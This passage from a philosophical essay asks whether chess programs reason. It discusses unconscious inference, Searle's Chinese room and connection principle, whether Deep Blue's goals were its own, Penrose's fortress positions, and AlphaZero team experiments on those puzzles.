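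They also argue that if we explain a person's thinking by smaller thinkers inside her, we then have to explain how those think. Either this goes on forever, or at some level we explain thinking without inference. They ask why, if we can do without inference at that level, we shouldn't do without it from the start.

Haugeland's point about levels of description suggests that an explanation can be useful even if a lower-level explanation doesn't need its terms. Engineers could explain how a chess program compares two scores by describing only voltages, but that would not show what the program has in common with one on different hardware that rejects the same capture because of the same recapture. Ludwig and Munroe accept that talk of inference can usefully describe how a system is organised, but deny that this makes the system a thinker.

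Some of Ludwig and Munroe's objections apply differently to the chess program than to the visual system. The visual system is part of a person, whereas the program is a whole system that contains both its "premises" and its choice, and selects moves according to a goal built into it. The case that it has concepts is weaker, because it can use its value for a queen only to play chess. Ludwig and Munroe would also say that the goal is only the designers', just as they say that people assign the 1s and 0s to a computer's voltages.

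Kiefer agrees with Ludwig and Munroe that the person does the inferring, and he denies that perception happens in a sealed-off module. They therefore disagree mainly about whether something so automatic can be the person's own doing. Montemayor (2019), in *Inferential Integrity and Attention*, looks for a middle position. He allows inferences without experience as long as the thinker controls them, and he identifies this control with attention. On his view, a driver who scans the road for cyclists could be responsible for what she infers from a movement at the edge of her vision, even if she was not conscious of drawing the inference.

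Laukaityte and Colombo (2025), in *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*, would drop the requirement of a personal thinker. They define inference as a transition from incoming and existing representations to a new one, where we can assess the transition as more or less rational given information that matters to the organism. Inference in this sense needs neither language nor conscious access, so parts of people, simple organisms and perhaps some artificial systems could all infer.

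Laukaityte and Colombo respond to the objection that their account confuses inference with association by saying that the two lie on a continuum. They also accept that it blurs the distinction between working out what is true and working out what to do, because they judge rationality partly by speed, economy and usefulness. This suits a chess program, whose calculations all serve the choice of a move. But nothing matters to the program the way food matters to a bacterium, so it is unclear whether the program has any organism-relevant information. Laukaityte and Colombo defend their definition as useful in science. Boghossian could accept that defence and still keep his own definition, which he chose to suit epistemology.

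### Searle's connection principle

Even if people reason unconsciously, Searle's connection principle would exclude the chess program, because it counts an unconscious state as mental only if the state could in principle become conscious. For Searle, a sleeping woman's belief that it rained is mental because she could wake up and think about it, but a process in her visual system that could never become conscious is only something her brain does, like regulating her heartbeat.

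Searle starts from the fact that we always think of things in a particular way. Someone who has never heard of hydrogen can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, although these are the same thing. Searle calls the way a mental state represents something its aspectual shape. He argues that facts about behaviour or neurons cannot by themselves determine which aspect a state has, since whatever leads her to water also leads her to H₂O. But he holds that a belief, while unconscious, consists only of neural activity. He concludes that this activity can be a belief about water, rather than about H₂O, only because it can cause a conscious thought with that aspect.

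On this view, people do reason unconsciously, but this counts as reasoning only because they can also reason consciously. The chess players in Kiesel's experiment could all consciously think that a rook attacks along its row, which the program cannot do. Proof that people can subtract without awareness would not show that the program reasons, since people can also subtract consciously.

One reply to Searle is that if a sleeping woman's neural state would cause a thought about water rather than about H₂O, something about that state must explain the difference. Neural facts then seem to determine the aspect under which the state represents water, and it is unclear why the state must also be able to cause a conscious thought. Searle can answer that the neurons cause the thought without themselves being about water under any aspect. But he then has to explain why a capacity to produce meaning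 later is enough to make the state a belief now.

A second reply is that differences in aspect can show up in processing. Berliner's CAPS-II, for example, could represent the same knight both by its value and by its duty to guard a rook, and only the duty mattered to whether the knight was overloaded. We can describe this difference without mentioning experience. Searle would say it is a difference in aspect only for the people who interpret the data, so this reply succeeds only if the program's states have some meaning of their own.

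The words "in principle" are also a problem for Searle. Suppose brain damage permanently prevents a man from becoming aware of a memory that still affects what he does. If the memory is mental because he could have become aware of it with different wiring, then early visual processes may be mental too, since different wiring might have made us aware of them. If only the actual wiring matters, then the damage has stopped the memory from being mental without changing how it works. Searle needs a principled way to separate states that are blocked from consciousness from states that could never be conscious, and it is hard to find one that doesn't already assume which states are mental.

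Finally, "conscious" could mean either available for reasoning and control or capable of being experienced. On the first reading, a chess program might satisfy the principle, at least if we don't assume in advance that it can't reason. On the second, Searle must show that experience, and not just availability, gives thoughts their aspects. The second reading is the substantive version of his claim, and experiments with hidden boards and sums do not test it.

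### From an unconscious step to an unconscious reasoner

The fact that a conscious person can take a step in reasoning unconsciously doesn't show that something with no consciousness at all could take it. In the same way, a diver can swim underwater for a minute without breathing, but it doesn't follow that a person who never breathed could swim. A submarine does travel underwater without breathing, but we know this because we understand what breathing does for a diver and what the engine does instead, and we couldn't have learned it by timing divers.

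The human experiments rely on consciousness in several ways. Kiesel's players had learned chess consciously, understood the instructions, and were ready to press a key for check. The hidden board only sped up a response they had already prepared. Sklar and colleagues had people consciously judge sums, partly in the hope that this would encourage them to solve the hidden ones. Even perceptual inference, if it is inference, normally ends in a conscious experience.

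Players may need consciousness only to acquire their knowledge of checking patterns. If so, a machine that got the same knowledge from a programmer could use it without ever being conscious. But if Searle is right that consciousness also gives the knowledge its meaning, the machine would have no knowledge to use. The experiments cannot decide between these possibilities, because every participant is conscious and could become conscious of what they know about chess or arithmetic. Good evidence of unconscious steps counts against the view that a thinker must experience each step of her reasoning. To conclude from this that a chess program reasons, one would also have to show that the program's states can be about queens and pawns even though none of them could ever become conscious.

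## Deep Blue and whether its goals and symbols are its own

A chess program's states may be about queens and pawns only because people gave them that meaning. The most famous program to face this objection is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. Critics say its symbols meant something only to the people who read them, its good moves came from its designers' intelligence, and the aim of winning was IBM's.

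Kasparov won the first of the six games, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the last in 19 moves, so Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built Deep Blue, described it in a 2002 paper. It had 480 custom chess chips, and in its longer searches during the match it averaged 126 million positions a second. Its evaluation function was of the same general kind as Shannon's but had about 8,000 features, and people set most of the weights by hand. Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster, prepared a book of about 4,000 opening positions with help from three other grandmasters.

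Hsu started the project alone as a student at Carnegie Mellon in 1985. He called a later talk about the chips *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, and admitted in a footnote that he had known "close to nothing".

### The chess room

In 1948 Turing wrote a chess program for a "paper machine", a set of simple steps in ordinary language for a person to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that the person need not otherwise know how to play chess. Searle later based an objection on a similar arrangement.

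Searle attacked the claim that a program could literally understand the stories it answered questions about in *Minds Brains Programs* (1980). He proposed testing any theory of mind by asking what it would be like if one's own mind worked as the theory describes. So he imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching some symbols with others by their shapes. In a 1990 version for Scientific American, people outside hand him a question in Chinese about his favourite colour. He follows the rules and hands back symbols meaning that it is blue, without knowing that anyone has asked him anything. The rule book is the program, its writers are the programmers, and he is the computer.

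Searle adapted the story to chess in *I Married a Computer* (1999), a review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. A man who can't play chess receives symbols that, unknown to him, stand for positions on a board. He looks up what to do and passes back symbols that stand for moves. If the rule book is good enough, he wins, and people outside wrongly conclude that he understands chess. Searle's argument runs roughly as follows:

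1. A program is a set of rules for manipulating symbols according to their shapes.
2. Thinking about chess requires states that are about pieces, moves and checkmate.
3. Manipulating symbols according to their shapes is not enough to make them about anything.
4. So running a chess program is not enough for thinking about chess.

The man in the room is supposed to show that the third premise is true. None of the premises mentions experience. In a reply to Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books a month later, Searle wrote that symbol manipulation alone does not make up thought content, "conscious or unconscious". Only his connection principle makes meaning depend on consciousness. The conclusion is also limited to what a program can do by itself. Searle allows that an artificial system with a different chemistry from neurons might be able to cause consciousness.

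Searle also accuses Kurzweil of confusing simulation with duplication, pointing out that a computer simulation of a stomach can't digest a pizza. Kurzweil replies that an artificial stomach could, and that he means a "functionally equivalent" re-creation of the brain. Searle responds that his pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to him in producing answers, but not in producing the conscious thoughts that go with doing arithmetic.

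Deep Blue really beat Kasparov, however, rather than just simulating a win. A computer that finds a checkmate and has someone play it on the board has really given checkmate. A good enough computer model of reasoning would be real reasoning if reasoning is like winning at chess, but not if it is like digestion. Searle's calculator example doesn't help us decide which it is like, because he chose conscious thought as the thing the calculator fails to duplicate.

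### Whether the whole system understands

Kurzweil's main reply is that the man is only the central processing unit, and that the understanding is spread across the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make while following it. He says that he understands English even though none of his neurons do. Searle answers that the man doesn't understand because he has no way to get from the symbols to what they mean, and neither does the whole computer.

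Searle can't infer that the whole system doesn't understand its symbols just because the man doesn't, since a whole can do things that its parts cannot. The man has no idea which symbols stand for rooks, but the rule book and his notes together distinguish rooks from pawns at every step. Searle's better answer is to let the man memorise the rule book and do everything in his head. The whole system is then in him, and he still doesn't know that he is playing chess.

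This shows that containing the program doesn't make the man a chess player, though something in him may still understand chess. If he learned that he was playing chess, and he wanted to lose, he could refuse to go on, but he would keep winning as long as he followed the rules. The goal that explained his moves would not be his own. Defenders of the systems reply take this as a sign of two thinkers in one head, while Searle would say that there is one thinker and some meaningless symbols.

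Kurzweil also complains that everyone outside would be dead before the man finished. At Deep Blue's average speed, a three-minute search covers about 23 billion positions. A man who dealt with one position a minute and never slept would need more than 43,000 years to choose one move. Searle says it is a misunderstanding to think that the man could actually carry out such a program, and he is right that slowness doesn't refute the argument. But the example relies on our imagining what the man would understand, and we have no similar way to imagine what a process of that size would understand. The systems reply therefore weakens the evidence for Searle's third premise but doesn't show that the premise is false. To show that the system has thoughts about chess, Kurzweil would have to explain what gives its symbols their meaning.

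### What makes a symbol stand for a rook

It may be easier to explain how symbols get their meaning in chess than in Chinese. The Chinese word for "hamburger" is about hamburgers, and nothing in Searle's Chinese room has ever had any connection with one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists a "robot reply" among the standard responses to Searle, which would connect the program to the world with cameras and arms. But chess hardly depends on the world outside the game. Haugeland calls games of this kind self-contained, because nothing except their own tokens, positions and moves makes any difference to them. In some chess sets each pawn is a different figurine, but they are all pawns because the rules let them make the same moves.

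Haugeland illustrates this with peg solitaire, in which the player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole, removes the peg that was jumped, and tries to finish with a single peg in the centre. The same game can be played with 33 labelled dominoes and two baskets, though it looks nothing like the peg version. Instead of jumping a peg, the player moves three dominoes with consecutive labels, such as B4, C4 and D4, each to the opposite basket. Each position and move in one version has a counterpart in the other. If being a peg in this game is a matter of playing a certain role, being a rook may be too. Deep Blue has a token that moves along ranks and files and can castle with another token, which the rules never allow to be captured. Perhaps the first token is a rook without anyone having to interpret it as one, because it does what a rook does.

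This is a better reply than the appeal to the whole system, but it doesn't explain how Deep Blue's token could represent a rook incorrectly. A wooden rook plays the role of a rook without being about anything. Deep Blue's token has to stand for a rook, so it must be able to misrepresent one. During the match, a member of the team sat opposite Kasparov, moved the pieces for the machine and entered Kasparov's moves. If he had entered the wrong square for a rook, Deep Blue would have calculated correctly from a position that wasn't on the board. The token would still have played a rook's role in the calculation, so role alone can't explain why this would have been a mistake. It would have been a mistake because the token was supposed to keep track of a particular piece.

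In the American Philosophical Association's newsletter *Philosophy and Computers* (2017), William Rapaport argues against Searle that semantics is nothing but syntax. On his broad definition, syntax covers the properties of the members of a single set of objects and the relations among them, and semantics covers the relations between two such sets. This suits chess well, because the pieces on the board are tokens in a formal game, just as Deep Blue's symbols are. But matching is symmetric, so the match between the board and Deep Blue's memory does not determine which is about the other. We say that the memory represents the board because the machine uses its memory to choose moves in the game, and because we correct the memory if the two differ.

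The rules for moving the pieces also don't determine which result to aim for, since they are the same in the variant where the player who is checkmated wins. A state that stands for checkmate therefore represents a win only in a system that works towards checkmate. So whether the symbols have their own meaning depends partly on whether the system has its own goal.

Victor Reppert, in *The computer objection* (2007), denies that a move means anything to a computer. He imagines a world without chess in which two computers magically appear in the Gobi desert and go through the same physical states as the programs Fritz and Shredder did in their last game. Reppert says they would not be playing chess, because there would be no people to provide the context that makes it a chess game. He may be right, since chess is a human institution, and a piece of paper exactly like a banknote would not be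 money in a world without money. But the machines could still be working out consequences. One would still leave a token where it was because moving it would allow the other to capture it.

### The comparison with a television set

Reppert uses Deep Blue to defend the argument from reason. Van Dyk (2020), in *Microphysicalism and Rationality*, describes this as a family of arguments that a position, usually naturalism or physicalism, is incompatible with rational inference. Computers seem to be a counterexample, because they are physical systems that appear to reason. Reppert answers that Deep Blue could beat Kasparov only because people with minds, such as Benjamin, had set it up to do so. He quotes the philosopher William Hasker, who says that a computer merely extends the rationality of the people who design and use it. On Hasker's view, a computer produces no rational insight of its own,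 just as a television set doesn't produce the news it shows.

Deep Blue sometimes passed on choices that people had made, much as a television passes on the news. In the last game, it sacrificed a knight on the eighth move, and Kasparov never recovered. That sacrifice came from the opening book, which people had prepared.

Once Deep Blue had left its opening book, though, the designers had no moves to pass on. Hsu barely knew chess, and Benjamin, who knew it well, could not have beaten Kasparov in a match by himself. Nobody on the team could have examined billions of positions for each move. The designers had to wait for Deep Blue to choose a move before they knew what it would play, whereas a broadcaster has to know the news before a television can show it.

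Hasker could reply that the insight lies in the method, which the designers supplied. But people also get their methods from others. In *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review, 2007), Dennett points out that Kasparov had benefited from hundreds of thousands of person-years of work on chess, passed on through players, coaches and books. We don't call him an extension of his coaches' rationality. Dennett also mentions Bobby Fischer's proposal to shuffle the pieces on the back row before each game, which would make memorised openings almost useless. Dennett says it is far from clear whether this would help people or computers more, since that depends on which relies more on rote memory.

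Dennett's other argument is weaker. He says that Kasparov's brain, so far as we know, is also a massively parallel search engine, though one with excellent ways of ignoring unlikely moves. Dennett is right that saying Kasparov used "intuition" only means that Kasparov doesn't know how he found the move. But if nobody knows how Kasparov's brain finds moves, nobody knows whether it searches for them. Dennett also says that no one has ever described a way to find them other than by computation, but even if that is true, not all computation is search. His point about inherited knowledge still holds, because it doesn't depend on Kasparov and Deep Blue choosing their moves in the same way.

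Kasparov still differs from Deep Blue, since he could question what his teachers told him and it could not question its weights. But that is an objection to what the machine could do, not to its having designers. Defenders of the argument from reason have a particular reason to keep these objections separate, because Reppert uses the argument to support theism, and if God designed human reason, then people also owe their rationality to a designer. Reppert would presumably answer that God gave people genuine insight, whereas programmers only arrange the parts of a machine. That may be so, but then what matters is insight, and the comparison with a television set doesn't show that Deep Blue lacked it.

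Richard Carrier attacks the argument from reason more directly in *Critical Review of Victor Reppert's Defense of the Argument from Reason* (Internet Infidels, 2004). The argument needs the premise that a belief isn't rationally inferred if nonrational causes can fully explain it. Carrier replies that a belief is dubious if the process that produced it was bad at finding the truth, and that the fact that a process is causal doesn't show whether it is bad at this.

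Oppy (2022), in *Anti-Naturalistic Arguments from Reason*, discusses a related example from the philosopher Richard Taylor, in which stones spell out a welcome to Wales. Taylor thinks it would be irrational to take the stones as evidence that one was entering Wales while thinking that they might have fallen that way by accident. He thinks it is similarly irrational to trust our senses if they have no purposeful origin. Oppy answers that some explanation must connect the message to the place, but it need not involve an agent. Evolution can explain why our senses are reliable even though nobody arranged for them to be.

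Deep Blue does well by Carrier's standard because its process was very good at finding strong moves. But the endgame database is even more reliable, and using it only involves looking up results. Carrier's reply shows that mechanical causes don't rule out rationality. To show that Deep Blue reasoned, we also have to point out that it compared what would happen after different moves.

### Whether Deep Blue cared about winning

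Dennett says the best computer chess differs from the best human chess in only one way, that computers don't know when to accept a draw. A person can base this decision on things outside the game, for example that life is short and some things matter more than chess. Computers also can't get bored or worry about losing the respect of other players. Dennett concludes that anyone who beats them has to do so fairly, but it could also be evidence that a computer has nothing at stake.

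Haugeland complained in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. He was more cautious two years later in his essay describing peg solitaire, where he listed caring, along with consciousness and original meaning, as something a computer might lack however intelligently it behaved. On this view, a system can't really mean anything unless its beliefs and goals matter to it. But he doubts that critics could defend this view if they met a robot that seemed ambitious, affectionate or embarrassed at the right times, especially if it seemed hurt when they called it unfeeling. He thinks they have a better chance of showing that computers will never even seem to have the full range of human common sense and values.

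Deep Blue certainly didn't seem to care about winning, and a critic might object that winning was therefore not its own goal. If caring means having certain feelings, this objection makes experience a condition of having a goal, which is close to what the critic was supposed to prove. If caring is instead a matter of how a goal affects the rest of what someone does, a player who cares about winning might lose sleep preparing for a game and still abandon it if her child fell ill. Deep Blue didn't care in this sense, because it had no other goals to weigh against winning. A machine with several goals could make such trade-offs, and nothing in this account implies that it would have to feel anything.

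### What would make a goal the machine's own

Someone who accepts that Deep Blue didn't need to care might still object that the goal belonged to IBM. But people often reason towards other people's goals. An accountant who works out how a client can pay less tax is reasoning, even if she doesn't mind how much tax the client pays. The critic will answer that she took on the client's goal for reasons of her own, such as wanting to be paid, whereas Deep Blue never took on anything. This is a real difference, but it concerns why she started and doesn't explain why her calculation would stop being reasoning without such a motive. So the critic needs to argue that Deep Blue had no goal at all and was only a tool for people who did.

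Philosophers have offered several accounts of how something could have purposes that don't depend on a designer. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) bases such purposes on natural selection. The function of a heart is to pump blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive and reproduce, which is partly why there are hearts now. Likewise, the function of thirst is to get an animal to drink. On this account, an animal's internal states can represent things correctly or incorrectly without anybody interpreting them.

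It is harder to see why this evolutionary history should make a goal the animal's own. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and the behaviour survived because it protected the bee's relatives in the hive. Saying that the bee has the goal of defending the hive doesn't imply that it chose the goal or gains from it. Evolution gave the bee a goal that serves something else, just as IBM did with Deep Blue. The main difference is that evolution has no intentions, so the bee's goal can't belong to anyone else. That explains why we don't call the goal borrowed, but it doesn't identify anything in the bee that Deep Blue lacks.

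Millikan's account also has a consequence that many people reject. If lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact copy of Kasparov, the copy would play chess just as well as he does. Millikan accepts that it would still have no beliefs or intentions, because it would have no evolutionary history. Someone who thinks the copy would mean something by its first move can't use a lack of evolutionary history to show that Deep Blue meant nothing by its moves.

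Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), argues that a system must learn in order to have reasons of its own. Suppose an animal has an internal state that indicates a certain kind of food, and through experience that state comes to control what the animal does because of what it indicates. What the state indicates then helps to explain the animal's behaviour. In a thermostat, the metal strip controls the furnace because an engineer knew what the strip indicated and wired it in, so the explanation depends on the engineer's reasons. Dretske treats purely inherited reflexes similarly, because he thinks natural selection explains why there are animals with a certain wiring but not why this particular animal is wired as it is. On his view, then, neither an inborn goal nor a designed one gives the individual reasons of its own.

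Deep Blue has a weak claim to goals of its own on this account, because people set most of its weights. Patrick Butlin develops Dretske's idea in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts them according to the rewards they receive, can be agents. Their training makes them sensitive to how their outputs affect what happens next, whereas other systems only learn to give a better output for each separate input. On Butlin's view, a chess network that learned from the results of its own games might have a goal that Deep Blue lacked. A difficulty with this view is that two machines could have identical weights, one set by hand and the other by training, and reject the same capture because of the same recapture, yet only the trained machine would have a goal of its own.

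A fourth account ties goals to self-maintenance. A bacterium has to keep taking in food or it will fall apart, so food clearly matters to it, whether or not anyone designed it. Deep Blue did not maintain itself by winning, and IBM retired it after it won. This account best explains why a living thing seems to have something at stake when a chess program doesn't. But if every goal had to serve self-maintenance, the account would exclude too much, because Kasparov didn't need to win to stay alive either. If a reasoner only has to have some goals of this kind, we would need to know why a need for food should turn calculations about chess into reasoning. A robot that found its own electricity and replaced its worn parts could presumably meet this requirement without being conscious.

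None of these accounts shows that an evolved goal counts for reasoning while a designed one doesn't. Dretske's account treats them alike, and Millikan's separates them by their history without showing why that history matters to how a move is chosen. Deep Blue does seem to have had a goal, since winning explains its choices even in positions its designers never considered. The goal was very limited, because the machine could neither weigh it against others nor give it up. Having such a goal is enough for the recapture to count against a capture, but not for the machine to have a view about whether winning was worth pursuing.

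### Whether winning was good for Deep Blue

Even if winning was Deep Blue's goal, winning may not have been good for it, because a system can have a goal without benefiting from achieving it. In people, goals and welfare often differ. A runner who finishes a marathon on a broken foot achieves her goal but harms herself, and a vaccine is good for a newborn who has no goal that it serves.

In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* (2014), the philosopher John Basl distinguishes two kinds of interests that machines could have. Psychological interests require mental capacities, while something could have what he calls teleo interests just because it is organised towards certain ends. A plant, for example, might have a teleo interest in getting light. Basl argues that we should treat current machines as if they lacked the capacities needed for psychological interests. They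 may have teleo interests, but he thinks people need not consider those when deciding what to do.

Teleo interests raise the same problem about origins as goals do. If getting light is good for a plant because the plant is organised to get it, then winning seems to be good for Deep Blue for the same reason. The fact that people designed Deep Blue doesn't seem enough to exclude it, since a plant would presumably still benefit from light if a biologist had designed it.

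Peter Singer avoids the problem by tying interests to sentience, the capacity to suffer or enjoy things. On his view, a stone has no interests because nothing we do to it can affect its welfare. The same holds for plants, if they feel nothing, and it would hold for Deep Blue. This explains why it seems absurd to feel sorry for a chess program that has just lost. But Singer's view concerns what can be good or bad for something, and it leaves open what is needed to choose a move for a reason. Someone who accepts it can consistently say that Deep Blue had a reason to protect its king and that being checkmated would not have harmed it.

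## Penrose's pawn-wall position and the demand for understanding

Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, beat several grandmasters in 1989, though it lost to Kasparov, as The New York Review of Books noted. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose used one of its mistakes to argue that computers lack understanding. According to a summary quoted by Whittington (1995) in *Computer Judgment*, an online discussion among chess programmers, Deep Thought, playing White, took a rook and lost, when even a beginner would have drawn by moving the king around behind a solid wall of pawns.

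### A capture that opens the wall

White has a king and eight pawns, and Black has the same plus two rooks and a bishop. Each white pawn directly faces a black one, so no pawn can advance, and the white pawns form an unbroken wall across the board. Black's rooks and bishop are stuck on the far side, where they cannot capture any pawn in the wall. White can draw by safely moving its king back and forth.

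White can take one of the rooks with a pawn, but that pawn is part of the wall. Hartston (1996), in *Chess / Deep Blue seizure*, explains that once the pawn leaves the wall, the black pawn it was blocking can advance, and Black eventually breaks through and wins. He says most computers take the rook anyway, because that leaves them one rook behind instead of two.

A program that uses Shannon's piece values arrives at this choice by counting material. Black starts two rooks and a bishop ahead, which is 13 points. If White only moves the king, White is still 13 points behind when the search stops. If White takes the rook, the deficit falls to 8, as long as the search stops before Black's breakthrough wins anything. The program compares −13 with −8 and takes the rook. The program that took a knight because it stopped before the recapture made a similar mistake, but it would have avoided it by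 looking just one move further.

A person can see that Black can never get through the wall. A search that looks ten moves ahead can establish only that Black does not get through in those ten moves. Hartston writes that machine thought has problems with "the concept of eternity".

Even so, programs of the time could sometimes avoid the mistake. One participant in Whittington's discussion left an ordinary chess program running on a home computer. After an hour and twenty minutes, it moved its king and scored the position as almost exactly level. Another participant, Walter Ravenek, had written a rule into his program, Arthur, to detect such positions by looking for a continuous chain of pawns that the stronger side could not capture. He later switched the rule off because it took time and had little practical value.

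Rules like this can be too narrow. Hartston replaced the white pawn that could take the rook with a bishop that can also take it. Taking the rook still loses, and he said a person who has seen the first position will have little difficulty with this one. Programs with a rule only for completely blocked pawns still went wrong. He thought the harder problem for programmers was that machines could not learn a new concept from an example.

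### From the mistake to awareness

Penrose's argument has five steps:

1. Deep Thought made a mistake that nobody who understood the position would make.
2. It made the mistake because it did not understand the position.
3. Understanding requires awareness.
4. Computation alone cannot produce awareness.
5. So no computer program understands anything.

To conclude that no program reasons, one would have to add that reasoning requires understanding.

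McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, describes Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* and the book before it as arguing that nobody can build an artificial mind without new physics. Penrose looks for that physics in quantum mechanics, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Roger Penrose on Why Consciousness Does Not Compute*. His conclusion therefore applies to anything that works only by running a program, however good the program, but he does not claim that only living things can be aware.

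Penrose supports the fourth step with a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent set of rules that a computer could follow and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, there is a true arithmetical statement that the rules cannot prove. Suppose that some program could prove everything a mathematician can see to be true. Penrose argues that she could work out the Gödel statement for that program and see that it is true, although the program could not prove it. He concludes that no program captures her understanding. A standard reply is that she can see this only if she knows that the program's rules are consistent, and the rules that describe her own thinking might be too complicated for her to know this. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) finds a second argument from Gödel's theorem in the book and considers it more interesting than the first. Most scholars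 reject arguments of this kind.

Even if Penrose is right about mathematics, Gödel's theorem does not limit what a computer can do in chess. Chess has finitely many positions, so a computer with enough time and memory could work out the result of every one, as computers have already done for positions with up to seven pieces. Penrose can extend his argument from mathematics to chess only through the third step, the claim that mathematicians and chess players both rely on awareness.

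That step depends on what "understanding" means. It could mean abilities such as explaining why the wall holds, recognising a similar wall elsewhere, and noticing when a capture would open it. We can test for these abilities, but we then need an argument that having them requires experience. "Understanding" could also mean the experience of suddenly seeing how things fit together. This does require awareness, but Deep Thought's mistake is then poor evidence that it lacked the experience, since a program could lack it and still leave the rook alone. We would also need a reason to think that reasoning requires the experience and not just the abilities.

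### The 2017 puzzle

In 2017 the newly founded Penrose Institute published another blocked position. White has a king and four pawns against a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) quotes the institute as saying that the puzzle would confound a computer, but that an average player should see that White can draw. The institute asked people to send in their solutions and describe how they found them, and hoped to scan the brains of the quickest solvers.

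In this position, Black can move only the three bishops, which are all on dark squares and so can never attack a king on a light square. White can draw by moving the king from one light square to another, without taking a rook or advancing the pawn that hems in Black's king. According to Penrose's explanation, reproduced in Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020), people understand this without needing to calculate.

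The engines' scores were badly wrong. By Shannon's values Black is 29 points ahead, and the engines gave similar figures. According to ChessBase, Fritz 13 put Black 31.72 pawns ahead and Houdini 5.01 gave a lead of 24.91. Doggers (2017), in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?*, reports that Stockfish 8 still had Black 28 ahead after five minutes.

But a wrong score does not have to produce a wrong move. In *Penrose Puzzle*, a discussion on a computer chess forum, Dann Corbit predicted that every strong engine would misjudge the position and still draw it. Penrose says, in an explanation reproduced on Futility Closet, that a few respondents ran the puzzle on chess programs. Strong programs did draw while scoring the position as a win for Black, though some programs on weak settings blundered. An engine can score every move as losing and still rank capturing a rook below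 moving the king, because the capture frees Black's pieces. It then has one of the reasons a person has for not taking the rook, but it doesn't represent the fact that Black can never make progress.

The puzzle is therefore a weaker example for Penrose than the pawn wall, where the wrong score led to the losing move. Friedel (2017) gives a better test in *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)*. White is far behind and must give up a bishop, and then pushes one pawn after another with check until the position is completely blocked. Friedel says engines choose a different move and lose.

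The difficulty of the 2017 puzzle also depends on how a program approaches it. With two bishops removed, Fritz 13 found the draw within seconds. A forum participant pointed out that a simple check of which pieces block which would show that only the bishops can ever move. A program could then treat the position as three bishops against a king and compute a complete table for it in about a tenth of a second. The institute's claim that the search would exceed all the computing power on Earth is true only of a program that does not first simplify the problem.

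### AlphaZero and a team of different players

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested whether a varied group of programs would do better on positions like these. They started with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and trained a team of ten players that shared one neural network. Nine of the players received an extra reward for reaching positions that the others did not, while the tenth was rewarded only for results.

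Their "Penrose set" had 53 positions, including the 2017 puzzle, a second puzzle by Penrose, variations on both, and other blocked positions. It did not include the pawn wall that defeated Deep Thought. Each program had to classify each position as a win, a draw or a loss, but did not have to find a move. In the longest test, the conventional engines had 20 minutes for each position, and AlphaZero and the team searched 100 million simulated lines.

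| Program | Positions judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 32% |
| AlphaZero | 45% |
| Team, with a rule to choose one player's answer | 50% |
| Team, counting a success if any player was right | 55% |
| Stockfish 15 | 57% |
| Crystal 4.1, a version of Stockfish with code for fortresses | 58% |

A fortress is a position that the weaker side can defend indefinitely, such as the pawn wall. Without having trained on Penrose's two puzzles, some members of the team solved both, while AlphaZero did not. But the team's advantage on the whole set was modest, and its best single player did about as well as the team with its selection rule. By the solutions that Zahavy and colleagues list, 46 of the 53 positions are draws, so a program that always answered "draw" would get 87% right. The engines did worse than that because they kept treating extra pieces as an advantage. These results cover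 engines available by 2023, so they do not show how well later engines would do.

A smaller version of AlphaZero, which took less than a day to train, evaluated only 4% of the puzzle set correctly. Zahavy and colleagues then trained it again, starting half of its practice games from the puzzle positions without giving it the solutions. Its score rose to 96%, and to 100% after further changes to the training. On the 2017 puzzle, it now scored moves to the light squares as draws and the other moves as losses.

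They also tested whether the program could apply what it had learned to new positions. After training on 36 randomly chosen positions, it judged 88% of the other 17 correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because always answering "draw" would do about as well. They then held back the 2017 puzzle and all of its variations, 17 positions in total, and trained the program on the rest. It got only 2 of the 17 right, so it had learned neither a general habit of answering "draw" nor a general concept of a fortress.

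This fits Hartston's complaint that machines fail to carry an idea from one position to another. Zahavy and colleagues attribute the failures to AlphaZero rarely meeting such positions when it plays against itself. They think a computer could in principle work out everything in the puzzles, but they accept that a gap remains between human and machine thinking.

### What a correct answer would change

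If a program can judge these positions correctly, the first two steps of Penrose's argument no longer apply to it. He could still say that the program does not understand what it is doing. Success can be weaker evidence of understanding than failure is of its absence. Getting a sum wrong may show that a student does not understand it, but she could get it right just by memorising the answer.

How a program gets the right answer matters. Ravenek's rule represents the chain of pawns and the stronger side's inability to capture any of them, which is very close to a person's reason for saying that the game is a draw. A program that finds the draw by searching for over an hour has no such general reason, though it does compare what would follow from different moves. An endgame table would neither have such a reason nor make such comparisons. If Penrose says that none of these programs understands,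 he is relying on the claims that understanding requires awareness and that computation cannot produce awareness, and no longer on the programs' mistakes.

No result in chess can refute those two claims, because neither is about how well a program plays. The brain scans the institute proposed would not settle them either. James Tagg, its director, told Futurism that for him a moment of insight is "an actual flash of light" (*This puzzle could reveal the key to human consciousness*). If everyone who solved the puzzle had such a flash, that would show that insight and experience occur together in people, but not that the experience produces the solution, since it might be an effect of having found it.

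### People who misjudge fortresses

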